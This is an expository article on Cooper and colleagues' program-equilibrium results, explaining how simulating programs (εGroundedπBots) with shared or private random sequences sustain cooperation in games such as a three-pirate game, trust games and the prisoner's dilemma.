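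The first term of the sequence shows whether the program has reached time step 0 and, after rescaling, serves as the common random number. Rescaling maps the interval from ε to 1 onto the interval from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.1, a first term of 0.62 becomes (0.62 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.58. In the coordination game, a policy that plays A below 0.5 and B above it would then play B. Every program gets the same number from the same term, so the two players always match and each has an expected payoff of 1.5.

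The theorem places no restriction on how the remaining program works, provided that the programs halt. The remaining program's average behavior after each possible record defines a strategy in the repeated game. If no strategy improves on the agreed one in the repeated game, then no program does in the program game. We can therefore find equilibria of programs by finding equilibria of the repeated game.

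### How a fixed list of actions replaces a lottery

In the game of fighting and relinquishing, the fair outcome is for each player to win the 10 half the time while the other gets nothing. The programs could use the common random number to decide who wins, but Cooper and colleagues' proof doesn't do this. Its policies receive past actions but not past random numbers, so they couldn't check whether a player who fought in an earlier round was supposed to. The programs themselves receive the later terms of the sequence and could check them. Cooper and colleagues expect a policy that does so to work too, but they don't prove it.

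The proof instead gives each round a fixed combination of actions. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, show how to choose the list so that it yields exactly the desired payoffs. Each player in the example should win with total probability 1/2. Go through the time steps in order, and let the player who is still owed more probability win each one. With ε = 0.1, the list begins:

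| Time step | Probability | Still owed to player 1 | Still owed to player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Player 1 (tie) |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Player 2 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.4 | 0.41 | Player 2 |
| 3 | 0.0729 | 0.4 | 0.329 | Player 1 |
| 4 | 0.0656 | 0.3271 | 0.329 | Player 2 |

If the list continues in this way, the probabilities of the time steps at which player 1 wins add up to exactly 1/2, and each player's expected payoff is 5. The list is fixed, but all the programs share the same random time step, which replaces the lottery. For example, the sequence 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 gives time step 2, where player 2 wins. For a game with m combinations of actions, this method can produce any payoffs that are feasible with correlation if ε is less than 1/m.

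A player can still gain by deviating from a list that has the right overall average. Suppose player 1 won every early round until the probabilities added up to about 1/2, and player 2 won every round after that. Each would still average about 5. But after the early rounds, player 1 would expect 0 from following the list and could get 2 by fighting. The list therefore has to give each player a high enough expected payoff from every round onward.

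The list in the table does so, because the average payoff from any later round onward stays between 4.4 and 5.6 for each player. For the general case, Fudenberg and Maskin first construct short cycles of actions whose average payoffs are all close to the desired payoffs, then apply their method to whole cycles. For small enough ε, the average payoff from every round onward stays as close to the desired payoffs as one likes.

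### The proof of the folk theorem

The rest of the proof makes following the list an equilibrium:

1. Choose payoffs that exceed every player's minimax payoff by more than 2δ, for some positive number δ.
2. Choose a list of actions that yields these payoffs on average and stays within δ of them from every round onward.
3. Let each policy play the next entry on the list as long as the record matches the list so far.
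4. If the record doesn't match, find the first player who departed from the list. The others then play independent private mixes that hold that player to the minimax payoff.

The punishers use private numbers in step 4, so they appear as symbols in later records. This doesn't lead to further punishment, because the policies depend only on the first departure. If one principal has switched programs, that principal's program must have departed first.

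A player who departs from the list gains at most M in that round, where M is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. On average, (1 − ε)/ε rounds follow. In those rounds, the player gets no more than the minimax payoff, although following the list would have paid at least δ more per round. Departing therefore doesn't pay if

M ≤ δ(1 − ε)/ε

The right-hand side grows without limit as ε approaches 0, so the condition holds whenever ε is small enough. In the example with ε = 0.1, a player whose turn it is to relinquish gains 2 by fighting. An average of nine rounds follow, and the player gets at most 2 in each instead of at least 4.4, so the player loses at least 21.6 on average over those rounds.

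The punishment in this proof lasts forever, which may lower the punishers' own payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin have to reward players for punishing, because they require every threat to be in the players' interest when it is carried out. A program equilibrium doesn't require this, since the principals have already submitted the code that punishes. Cooper and colleagues add that policies could punish less harshly, stopping once the deviator is worse off than it would have been had it followed the list. If the deviator's actions were hidden, the policies would have to assume that those actions had been as profitable as possible.

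### Three pirates and a lawyer

Cooper and colleagues apply the theorem to a game between three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. The payoffs are as follows:

| What the pirates do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer and the others cooperate | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for each of the others |
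| One defects and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 for the defector, 0 for the others |
| Exactly two defect | 14 for each defector, 0 for the third |
| All three defect | 14 each for pirates 1 and 2, 0 for pirate 3 |
| Two or three hire lawyers | 9 each, whatever anyone else does |

Any two pirates can limit the third pirate's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so no pirate's minimax payoff is more than 9. (Pirate 3's is 0, because pirates 1 and 2 leave nothing if they both defect.) Each pirate gets 10 from mutual cooperation, which is therefore strictly individually rational, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which all three cooperate.

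The programs can achieve this if each cooperates when the record shows only cooperation and otherwise hires a lawyer. Suppose one principal submits a program that always defects. At time step 0, which has probability ε, the others have an empty record and cooperate, so the defector gets 14. At every later time step, both others have seen the defection and hire lawyers, so the defector gets 9. The defector's expected payoff is 9 + 5ε, which is at most 10 if ε is at most 1/5. With ε = 0.1, it is 9.5.

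The same limit on ε applies to programs that wait before they defect. Defecting for the first time in the real game gains at most 4, and having defected in an earlier simulated round loses at least 1. The earlier round is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely, so defecting doesn't raise the expected payoff if this ratio is at least 4, which requires ε to be at most 1/5.

A pirate doesn't gain by randomising privately either. Suppose a pirate's program always consults its private numbers and defects with probability q. The others see the symbol at every time step except 0, and both hire lawyers. With ε = 0.1, the pirate's expected payoff is 0.1 × (10 + 4q) + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 + 0.4q. If q is 0.01, the payoff is 9.104, even less than the 9.5 from open defection.

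The punishment works only because the other two pirates hire their lawyers at the same time step. If only one of them hired a lawyer, the defector would still get 14 and the other two would get nothing. They do so together because the shared sequence gives them both the same record. With only private coins, one could see a defection that the other missed.

### Why a visible coin does not make punishments harsher

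If the punishers share a random sequence, it might seem that they could use it to push a deviator below the minimax payoff. A secret common coin can do this, as in the earlier example where player 3 loses 1 if players 1 and 2 both choose the letter that player 3 didn't name. The result depends on what player 3 can see:

| How players 1 and 2 choose their letters | Player 3's expected payoff |
|---|---|
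| Each flips a private coin | −0.25 |
| They follow a common coin that player 3 can't see | −0.5 |
| They follow a common coin that player 3 can see | 0 |

In the correlated program game, player 3's program receives the shared sequence too. If players 1 and 2 both choose A because the shared coin came up heads, player 3's program can name A and lose nothing. Players 1 and 2 therefore punish player 3 less severely with the shared coin than with private coins.

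The argument works for any game. Once the shared numbers are fixed, the punishers' remaining randomness is private, so their actions are independent. By definition, the target has a reply to any independent mixes that earns at least the minimax payoff. The target's program can choose this reply separately for each value of the shared numbers, so its average payoff can't fall below the minimax payoff.

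Against correlated εGroundedπBots, a principal can submit a program that reconstructs the record of earlier rounds, finds the mix that each opponent's policy prescribes for that record, and plays the best reply. This isn't circular, because the opponents' policies respond only to earlier rounds. Every equilibrium of these programs must therefore give each player at least their minimax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin call this payoff the player's reservation value and treat it as a lower bound for every equilibrium, whether or not the players repeat the game.

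Punishers could push the target's payoff lower only with a random sequence that they share with each other but not with the target. The correlated program game doesn't provide one.

### Where a shared sequence could come from

Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of random numbers, and that it isn't obvious which one the programs should use or how to turn it into a stopping rule. Oesterheld agreed that having to coordinate on this is a disadvantage compared with the original εGroundedπBot. If the programs read different sequences, each still simulates a coherent repeated game, but the games differ, so the programs' real actions are no more coordinated than with private randomness.

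Different values of ε cause less trouble. Suppose program 1 uses 0.1, program 2 uses 0.5, and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Program 1 looks back on two rounds and program 2 on only one, because 0.35 is below 0.5. The programs still halt, and they may cooperate if their policies are simple. But they are no longer playing the same repeated game, so the folk theorem doesn't apply.

The principals can also generate the sequence themselves by extending the jointly controlled lottery from a single number to a sequence. Each principal would write an infinite random sequence into their program, and the programs would combine the sequences term by term.

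No program text can contain an infinite list of arbitrary numbers, so Cooper and colleagues suggest that each principal include a random seed of k bits in their program. The programs add the seeds bit by bit, as in the one-bit lottery. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. They then feed the result into a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random.

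A finite seed brings back the problem of a known last round. There are only 2^k possible combined seeds, and so at most 2^k sequences, one of which has the largest time step. A program at that time step can't be in a simulation, so it can defect without any later program reacting. The time steps just before it are also less secure, because few sequences lead to later ones.

Longer seeds make this harder to exploit. A 20-bit seed gives about a million sequences, and with ε = 0.1 the largest time step would typically be around 130. A principal could easily generate all the sequences and find it. But the programs reach that time step with a probability of about one in a million, so a pirate who defected there would gain about 0.000004 gold pieces on average. A 128-bit seed gives more than 10^38 sequences, far too many to generate. Cooper and colleagues hope that the computation needed for the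 search and the shrinking gain would make the problem negligible in practice, but they leave the details to future work.

If the seeds are in the source code, a program that can read all of them could also detect a simulation more directly, by computing the full sequence and checking whether the one it received is missing its first terms. Removing the seeds from the code before the programs run would prevent this, but the principals would then have to trust whoever removes them.

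## What simulating programs can sustain with private coins only

Cooper and colleagues also give a version of their program for games without a shared sequence, which they call the uncorrelated εGroundedπBot. Each program still builds a record of simulated rounds, but it uses random numbers that the other programs don't have. Three programs therefore end up with three different records, so one may punish while another cooperates. Some agreements still hold, but the pirates' agreement to cooperate doesn't.

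### The same program with a private sequence

The program works like the correlated one, except that it finds its time step T in its private sequence and runs every player's program on shortened copies of that sequence. Its policy may also use the random numbers up to and including the first one below ε.

The record contains only ordinary actions, without the special symbol for private randomising. Policies can't punish programs for reading private numbers here, because every program must read them to find its own time step.

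The halting and running-time results still hold even though each real program has its own sequence, because all the runs that one program starts, directly or indirectly, use the same sequence.

Each player's record is therefore consistent in itself, but the other players may have simulated a game that went differently. Oesterheld told Filan that without shared randomness these records are "complete fiction", and gave an example in which two players want to deter a third, Alice. One player's simulations may show the two of them catching Alice and punishing her together, while the other's show everybody cooperating.

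Each program's action still has the same distribution as that player's action in the last round of the repeated game, but the players' actions are now independent. In the game of fighting and relinquishing, a fixed list of winners gave each player 5, because both programs looked up the same entry. With private sequences, each program looks up the entry for its own time step. Each player still fights half the time, but sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does, so each player's expected payoff is only 3.

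### Hiding a deviation behind one late number

A long record can make up for the lack of a shared sequence when a program makes a fresh random choice at each time step, since even a rare deviation should show up in one of many simulated rounds. If the program defects 1% of the time and ε = 0.1, an opponent has an 8.3% chance of finding at least one defection in its record.

A deviator can avoid this by making the same choice at every time step. For example, pirate 1's program can find the first number below ε, look at the number right after it, and defect if that number is below q and cooperate otherwise. Simulations remove terms only from the front of the sequence and never remove the first number below ε, so the number after it is the same in every run that an opponent starts. The opponent therefore sees pirate 1 either defect in every round or cooperate in every round. With q = 0.01, the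 opponent now notices a defection with probability 0.9%, because pirate 1 must defect and the opponent must have a time step of at least 1.

The table shows one possible draw for the three pirates, with ε = 0.1 and q = 3/4.

| Whose sequence | First terms | Time step | Number after the low one | Pirate 1's action on this sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.41 | 2 | 0.41 | Defects |
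| Program 2 | 0.48, 0.07, 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | Defects |
| Program 3 | 0.91, 0.55, 0.77, 0.02, 0.88 | 3 | 0.88 | Cooperates |

Only the first row determines what pirate 1 really does. Program 2 finds a defection in its record and hires a lawyer. Program 3 finds three rounds of cooperation and cooperates. One lawyer isn't enough, so pirate 1 gets 14 and the others get nothing. With a different draw, both of the others could hire lawyers when pirate 1 really cooperates.

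With a shared sequence, all three programs would read the same late number, so pirate 1's opponents would notice whenever it really defected, except at time step 0. With private sequences, each opponent notices with probability at most q, whether or not pirate 1 really defects and whether or not the other opponent notices.

Filan suggested that one player might also mistake another player's punishment of Alice for a first defection. Oesterheld thought this would not happen. If a program simulates someone punishing Alice, its record also shows Alice defecting in an earlier round, because all the simulated players use the same random numbers. Each program can therefore tell who defected first in its own record, but the real programs may still disagree about whether anyone defected.

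### The pirates without a common coin

Each pirate gets 10 if all three cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose all three submit uncorrelated εGroundedπBots that always cooperate with each other, and pirate 1 then switches to the program above with q = 3/4. Each of the other two programs has a clean record, and so cooperates, with probability at least 1/4. Otherwise, it can punish in any way. Two punishments are worth considering.

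If the others punish by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, at most one hires a lawyer. Pirate 1 then gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, an average of 13. The expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10 3/4

If the others punish by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 when defecting, which happens 3/4 of the time. When pirate 1 cooperates, the payoff is 10 only if both of the others cooperate too, and 0 if either defects. The expected payoff is

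3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32

Combining the two punishments doesn't help. If one of the other two pirates defects, the other's lawyer is useless, so any mixture gives pirate 1 at least as much as the harsher of the two punishments. Pirate 1 therefore gets at least 10 21/32 by switching, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for any value of ε.

The table shows that the choice of q matters. It assumes that each opponent notices with probability exactly q, the highest probability an opponent can achieve.

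| Probability q of defecting | Pirate 1's payoff if the others hire lawyers | Pirate 1's payoff if the others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Defection deters a pirate who defects rarely, because it often occurs in games where that pirate is cooperating. Lawyers deter a pirate who defects nearly always, because both of the others then usually notice. Neither punishment works when q is between about 0.70 and 0.88.

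The pirates can still get 9 each. If all three always hire lawyers, no pirate can change anything by switching alone.

### Which payoffs remain possible

Cooper and colleagues generalise the pirate argument into a condition that every equilibrium of these programs must satisfy. Suppose the players agree on mixed strategies that give player i an expected payoff of vᵢ. Player i then departs from the agreement with probability q, and each opponent independently punishes with probability q and otherwise keeps to the agreement. If some departure of this kind gives player i an expected payoff above vᵢ whatever punishments the opponents choose, the agreement can't be an equilibrium.

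An opponent may choose a different punishment for each forbidden action. But if player i deviates by randomizing over several forbidden actions, the action in the opponent's record may differ from the one player i actually takes.

To write this as a formula, let sᵢ be player i's agreed mix and s′ the mix that player i uses when departing. Let Sⱼ(a) be player j's reply to seeing action a, and Sⱼ(s′) the average of these replies when a follows s′. Player i's expected payoff from departing is then

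Wᵢ(q, s′, S) = uᵢ[ (1 − q)sᵢ + qs′, and (1 − q)sⱼ + qSⱼ(s′) for every other player j ]

where uᵢ is player i's payoff in the base game. In every equilibrium of uncorrelated εGroundedπBots, each player i must have

vᵢ ≥ min over S of [ max over q and s′ of Wᵢ(q, s′, S) ]

This holds for any ε, even though opponents notice with probability only (1 − ε)q, because an opponent at time step 0 has an empty record and can't react. Failing to react with probability ε has the same effect as choosing a milder punishment, which the minimum already covers.

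The condition that guarantees an equilibrium is almost the same, except that every departure must cost player i at least a fixed multiple of its probability. For some positive number λ,

vᵢ ≥ min over S of [ max over q and s′ of ( Wᵢ(q, s′, S) + λq ) ]

The paper has −λq where its proof requires +λq. If this condition holds for every player, uncorrelated εGroundedπBots can achieve the agreed payoffs in equilibrium when ε is small enough.

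The proof needs this margin for two reasons. First, opponents notice a deviation with probability slightly below q, because of time step 0. Second, each program produces its mix by following a fixed list of definite actions, one for each time step, and the remaining part of the list only approximates the agreed mix, which a deviator can exploit by choosing when to depart. The deviator's benefit from both imperfections is at most a small multiple of q, and that multiple shrinks to 0 with ε, so a loss of λq outweighs it once ε is small enough.

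The two conditions disagree only when the best deviation leaves the deviator's payoff unchanged or lowers it by less than any fixed multiple of q. This can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and cooperating against a defector gives 0. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator varies across the table. In each case, the deviator defects with probability q, and the other program responds by defecting with probability q.

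| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Deviator's expected payoff | Necessary condition | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 − 2q | Holds | Holds |
| 5 | 3 − q − q² | Holds | Holds |
| 6 | 3 − 2q² | Holds | Fails |
| 7 | 3 + q − 3q² | Fails | Fails |

When the payoff is 6, departing loses the deviator 2q². For small q, this loss is smaller than λq, however small λ is, so time step 0 is enough to make departing profitable. Since the other program detects the departure only with probability (1 − ε)q, the deviator's payoff is actually 3 + 3εq − 2(1 − ε)q², which is more than 3 when q is small. Mutual cooperation therefore isn't an equilibrium of these programs for any positive ε, even though it satisfies the necessary condition.

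When the payoff is 7, a simpler test rules out cooperation. If q is very small, two players hardly ever depart from the agreement in the same game, so we can just add up the effects of each player departing alone. The deviator gains 4 by defecting alone and loses 3 when the other player defects alone. The total is positive, so defecting rarely enough benefits the deviator. In general, an agreement fails if some player has a departure for which this total is positive under every punishment.

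Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot also fails once the payoff reaches 6. Looking back over more rounds doesn't raise this limit, because a deviator can make all the rounds look alike. With a shared sequence, cooperation would be possible in all four rows for small enough ε, because 3 is more than the minimax payoff of 1.

### When payoffs add up player by player

The pirates fail because their punishment depends on a combination of actions: two lawyers stop a defector, but one does nothing. In other games, each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others do. Payoffs of this kind are additively separable:

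uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ)

The prisoner's dilemma in the first row of the table above is an example. A player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects gets 1 for themselves. The payoffs in the other three versions don't split up in this way.

With separable payoffs, expected payoffs depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether the players' actions are correlated. The programs choose each action as often as the players in the matching repeated game do, so their expected payoffs are the same. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the folk theorem holds again, so uncorrelated εGroundedπBots can achieve any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and strictly individually rational. Allowing correlation would add no payoffs in these games.

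The result also follows from the sufficient condition. Let mᵢ be player i's minimax payoff. If the others punish as harshly as they can, player i's expected payoff from departing with probability q is at most

(1 − q)vᵢ + qmᵢ = vᵢ − q(vᵢ − mᵢ)

Player i therefore loses at least λq from any departure, where λ = vᵢ − mᵢ. There are no terms in q², because no player's effect on payoffs depends on what another player does. The punishers don't need to randomise either, since each can choose the action that gives player i the least.

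The theorem covers the game in which player 1 has to punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defected first. The uncorrelated program's record shows which one did, so the policies used with the device that simulates the whole interaction also work here. Player 1 punishes the first defector, and players 2 and 3 defect once either of them has defected.

Suppose principal 2 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Player 2 gains 5 from each defection. Player 1's punishment and player 3's defection each cost player 2 an amount of 3, and each follows with probability at least (1 − ε)q. Player 2's expected gain is therefore at most

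5q − 6(1 − ε)q = (6ε − 1)q

This is negative if ε is below 1/6. With ε = 0.1, player 2 loses at least 0.4q. Player 1 may well punish in a game where player 3 cooperates, or in one where player 2 didn't defect, but player 2's average loss is the same. A program that always defects gets 5 + 6ε, the same as a constant defector gets with the device, if it refuses each request with probability ε.

### Spelling out a mixture over time steps

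Cooper and colleagues claim that their program achieves a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's, even without shared randomness. The additional equilibria include some in two-player games, where Oesterheld's program also halts. Their program can check whether an opponent is keeping to a mixed strategy.

Their example is a trust game. Player 1 receives $3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 is then either greedy, keeping $4 and returning $2, or charitable, keeping $2 and returning $4.

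| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is charitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

If player 2 is always greedy, player 1 does better by keeping the money, and player 2 gets nothing. In a fairer agreement, player 1 always sends the money and player 2 is charitable about half the time. Player 2 would rather be greedy more often, so player 1 needs a way to punish excess greed without punishing the agreed amount.

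Oesterheld's original program can't do this, because its policy depends only on the opponent's last action. If player 1 keeps the money after a greedy action, player 1 also punishes a player 2 who sticks to the agreement. If player 1 sends the money anyway, player 2 can always be greedy.

The uncorrelated εGroundedπBot also knows which round it is looking at. Player 2's policy can therefore be charitable in odd-numbered rounds and greedy in even-numbered ones. Player 1's policy keeps the money if the last recorded round was odd and player 2 was greedy in it, and otherwise sends it. A program at time step T acts as the player in round T + 1, so player 2 is charitable whenever its time step is even. This happens with probability

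ε + ε(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, player 2 is charitable 52.6% of the time. Player 1 expects about 3.05 and player 2 about 2.95.

If player 2 is always greedy, player 1 keeps the money whenever the last recorded round was odd, which happens 47.4% of the time, and player 2's expected payoff drops to about 2.11. Being greedy in only some of the odd rounds also lowers player 2's expected payoff. For small ε, Cooper and colleagues put the loss from switching to greed with probability q at about q(2 + q). This figure matches a slightly harsher policy, in which player 1 keeps the money after any past departure from the pattern, but the milder policy above is enough to deter player 2.

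Player 1 has no reason to depart from the agreement, because sending yields 3.05 on average and keeping yields 3. Private sequences help because player 1's time step gives no information about player 2's. If the two programs shared a sequence, player 1's program could identify the time steps at which player 2 is greedy, keep the money at those, and send it at the others. Player 1's expected payoff would then be 3.53, and player 2's policy would need its own punishment.

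Tennenholtz's programs check a mixed strategy by comparing the probabilities in the program text. The uncorrelated εGroundedπBot checks it action by action, so the principals must agree on the pattern as well as the probabilities. Suppose principal 2 intends to be charitable half the time but submits a program that flips a fresh fair coin at each time step. With ε = 0.1, player 1's program finds greed in an odd last round 23.7% of the time and keeps the money. Player 2's expected payoff is then only about 2.29, although a fair coin is very slightly greedier than the agreed pattern.

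## The limit for every program that only simulates

Cooper and colleagues prove a limit on what programs can achieve without a shared coin if they learn about their opponents only by running them. The limit rules out cooperation in the pirates' game, so the uncorrelated εGroundedπBot's failure there is not specific to its design. In some other games, though, different simulating programs do better than it does.

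### What counts as only simulating

Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the submitted programs only by running them. It may choose any random sequence for each run, but each opponent it gives a submitted program must be either another simulationist program or one of the submitted programs.

The definition is recursive and starts from programs such as one that always defects. That program is simulationist because it makes no use of its opponents. A program that runs its opponent against the always-defecting program is therefore simulationist too, and so on. The uncorrelated εGroundedπBot also qualifies.

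Without the restriction on opponents, a program could get information about another program's text without reading it. Suppose program 1 runs program 2 against a checker, which cooperates only if its opponent's text contains a certain word. If program 2 is an εGroundedFairBot, it usually runs the checker on its own text and copies the result, so its action reveals whether the word is there. Oesterheld told Filan that this would "smuggle this non-behaviorism back in".

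With three players, the leak can be complete. Suppose the checker tests whether its two opponents' texts are identical. Program 1 runs program 2 with the checker and program 3 as its opponents. Program 2 runs its first opponent (the checker) against its second (program 3) and a text stored in program 2's own code, then returns the result. The result that program 1 receives shows whether program 3 matches the stored text, although neither program 1 nor program 2 compares any texts. Program 1 could then respond differently to two versions of program 3 that always behave alike.

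### Taking more than one sample

Repeated sampling helps in this version of the trust game:

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

As in the earlier trust game, player 1 can send $3, which doubles to $6, but player 2 now either is greedy and keeps all $6 or is fair and returns $4. The players would like to agree that player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair, but player 2 would gain $4 by being greedy.

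Suppose program 1 runs program 2 once and sends the money only if that run is fair. If program 2 is greedy with probability q, program 1 sends with probability 1 − q, and player 2 then gets 2 + 4q on average. Player 2's expected payoff is

(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

This reaches its maximum of 2.25 at q = 1/4, so principal 2 gains by switching to a program that is sometimes greedy.

Now suppose program 1 runs program 2 twice, on independent random sequences, and sends only if both runs are fair. Player 2's expected payoff becomes

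(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³

This is never more than 2, so greed no longer pays.

| Probability q of greed | Player 2's payoff with one sample | With two samples | With ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 1.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.004 |

When q is small, player 2 gains about 4q from greed. Each sample catches a greedy run with probability q. Player 1 then keeps the money, and player 2 usually loses the payoff of 2 it would have got for being fair. With one sample, player 2 therefore loses only about 2q on average. With two samples it loses about 4q, which cancels the gain, and the remaining terms make greed unprofitable.

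In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues describe, program 2 is fair and runs no other program. Program 1 splits its random sequence into odd and even entries and runs program 2 once on each. Principal 1 has no reason to switch programs, because it already gets 4, player 1's highest payoff in the game.

The uncorrelated εGroundedπBot can't sustain this agreement. It may run program 2 at many time steps, but principal 2 can again use a late random number to make all those runs alike, so ten runs reveal no more than one. The odd and even entries, by contrast, have no numbers in common.

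Repeated sampling is safe here because program 2 doesn't simulate anyone, so every run ends immediately. Oesterheld told Filan that if only one player simulates, that player could run the opponent 10,000 times. If both programs ran each other twice on fresh random numbers, the simulations could multiply without end. To avoid this, every sample must come from an earlier time step than the program's own. In the trust game, program 2 is always at time step 0 and program 1 is always at time step 1.

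### Ruling out threats never to finish

A switch of programs counts as a deviation only if all the programs still halt. A program could therefore loop forever whenever a simulation returns a forbidden action, and no deviation it detected would count. Principals who submitted such programs could enforce almost any outcome, even one that gives a player less than the minimax payoff.

The theorem therefore covers only programs that don't use endless loops as a punishment. It requires that all the programs still halt almost surely if one principal switches to a program that halts on every input on which the old one halted. Both versions of εGroundedπBot satisfy this condition, because the random numbers alone determine which simulations they start, whatever actions those simulations return.

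### Every simulating program has a depth

A program's simulations may start other simulations, forming a tree. The program's depth is the number of levels of simulation below it. A program that runs no simulations has depth 0, and one that simulates only depth-0 programs has depth 1. The depth depends on the random sequence, but it is finite with probability 1 because the programs halt. For an uncorrelated εGroundedπBot, the depth is the time step. When the programs have only private sequences, their depths are independent.

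A principal can use this depth to hide a deviation. The new program first runs the old one and counts the levels of simulation. If the depth is below some threshold t₀, it does what the old program would have done. Otherwise, it deviates. (It also checks that its opponents are the original ones, and behaves like the old program if they aren't. This makes it non-simulationist, but principals may deviate to programs of any kind.)

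An opponent at depth t₀ or less can't detect the switch. Its tree contains the deviator's program only at depths below t₀, where the old and new programs act alike. Starting from the deepest runs, Cooper and colleagues prove that every run in the tree returns the same action as before. A simulationist program can detect a change in the deviator's text only through the actions these runs return.

Suppose the players agree on one definite action each, which gives player i a payoff of vᵢ. Let Tᵢ be the depth of player i's program, and define

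p = probability that Tᵢ ≥ t₀

qⱼ = probability that Tⱼ ≥ t₀ + 1

Player i then deviates with probability p, and each opponent j detects this with probability at most qⱼ. By the theorem, the agreement can be an equilibrium only if, for every threshold t₀ and every deviation, the others have punishments that keep player i's expected payoff at or below vᵢ. A similar condition applies to agreements on mixed strategies, in which a player may act differently at different depths.

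The theorem assumes that every opponent who is deep enough has exact information about how the deviator would play at each lower depth, including the probabilities. This makes punishment easier than it is for real programs, which get only a limited number of sampled actions. Real programs may therefore be unable to achieve an agreement that passes this test.

### Why no simulating program saves the pirates

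In the pirates' game, cooperation pays 10 each, a lone defector gets 14, and two lawyers hold everyone to 9. Suppose that some simulationist programs, with any distribution of depths, sustain cooperation:

1. Let t₀ be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects at depth t₀ or more, so it defects with some probability p of at least 3/4.
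2. If either of the others punishes by defecting, there are never two lawyers, and pirate 1 gets 14 whenever it defects. This gives it at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. The others must therefore hire lawyers.
3. Suppose pirate 3 always detects the deviation and pirate 2 detects it with probability q. Pirate 1 gains 4 when it defects and pirate 2 misses it, and loses 1 whenever pirate 2 hires a lawyer. To deter pirate 1, 4p(1 − q) must be no more than q, so q must be at least 4p/(4p + 1). Since p is at least 3/4, q must be at least 3/4 too.
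4. Pirate 2 detects the deviation only at depth t₀ + 1 or more, so pirate 2's program must reach that depth with probability at least 3/4.
5. Pirate 2 could then switch to a program that defects at depth t₀ + 1 or more. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must reach depth t₀ + 2 with probability at least 3/4.

Step 5 contradicts step 1, where t₀ was the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with that probability. Sampling more often can't resolve the contradiction, because the argument already assumes that every program detects the deviation if it simulates deeply enough to reach it.

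Suppose all three programs are uncorrelated εGroundedπBots with ε = 0.1. The probability of reaching depth 2 is 0.81, and the probability of reaching depth 3 is 0.729. Pirate 1 sets the threshold at 2 and defects with probability 0.81. The other two both detect this with probability 0.729 × 0.729, or about 53%. Pirate 1's expected payoff is then about 10.99 if the others punish with lawyers, and more if they defect.

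Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which relies on comparing the programs' texts, covers the payoff of 10 for each pirate. Cooper and colleagues conclude that programs that only simulate each other can't achieve all the payoffs in the theorem without shared randomness.

### Which two-player agreements the theorem leaves open

The theorem also excludes some agreements between two players. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator pays 7 and the other payoffs are still 3, 1 and 0. If player 1 defects with probability p and player 2 punishes by defecting with probability q, player 1 expects

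3 + 4p − 3q − 3pq

This is at most 3 only if q is at least 4p/(3 + 3p). Suppose player 1's program reaches some depth with probability 1%. To deter player 1 from defecting at that depth or beyond, player 2's program must reach the next depth with probability at least 1.32%. To deter player 2, player 1's program must reach the depth after that with probability at least 1.74%. But a program can't be more likely to reach a greater depth than a smaller one. Limiting the depth doesn't help, because the player whose program can go deepest could defect there undetected.

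The required probabilities behave differently when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is lower:

| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Required probability q | Sequence that starts from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2p/(3 + p) | 1%, 0.66%, 0.44% |
| 6 | 3p/(3 + 2p) | 1%, 0.993%, 0.987% |
| 7 | 4p/(3 + 3p) | 1%, 1.32%, 1.74% |

When the payoff is 5, great depths can become steadily less likely without making defection profitable.

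Cooper and colleagues prove that the theorem never excludes a two-player agreement that meets three conditions:

- Each player gets more than their minimax payoff.
- Any other pair of strategies leaves at least one player worse off.
- If each player's departure happens alone and the resulting changes in payoff are added up, at least one player loses.

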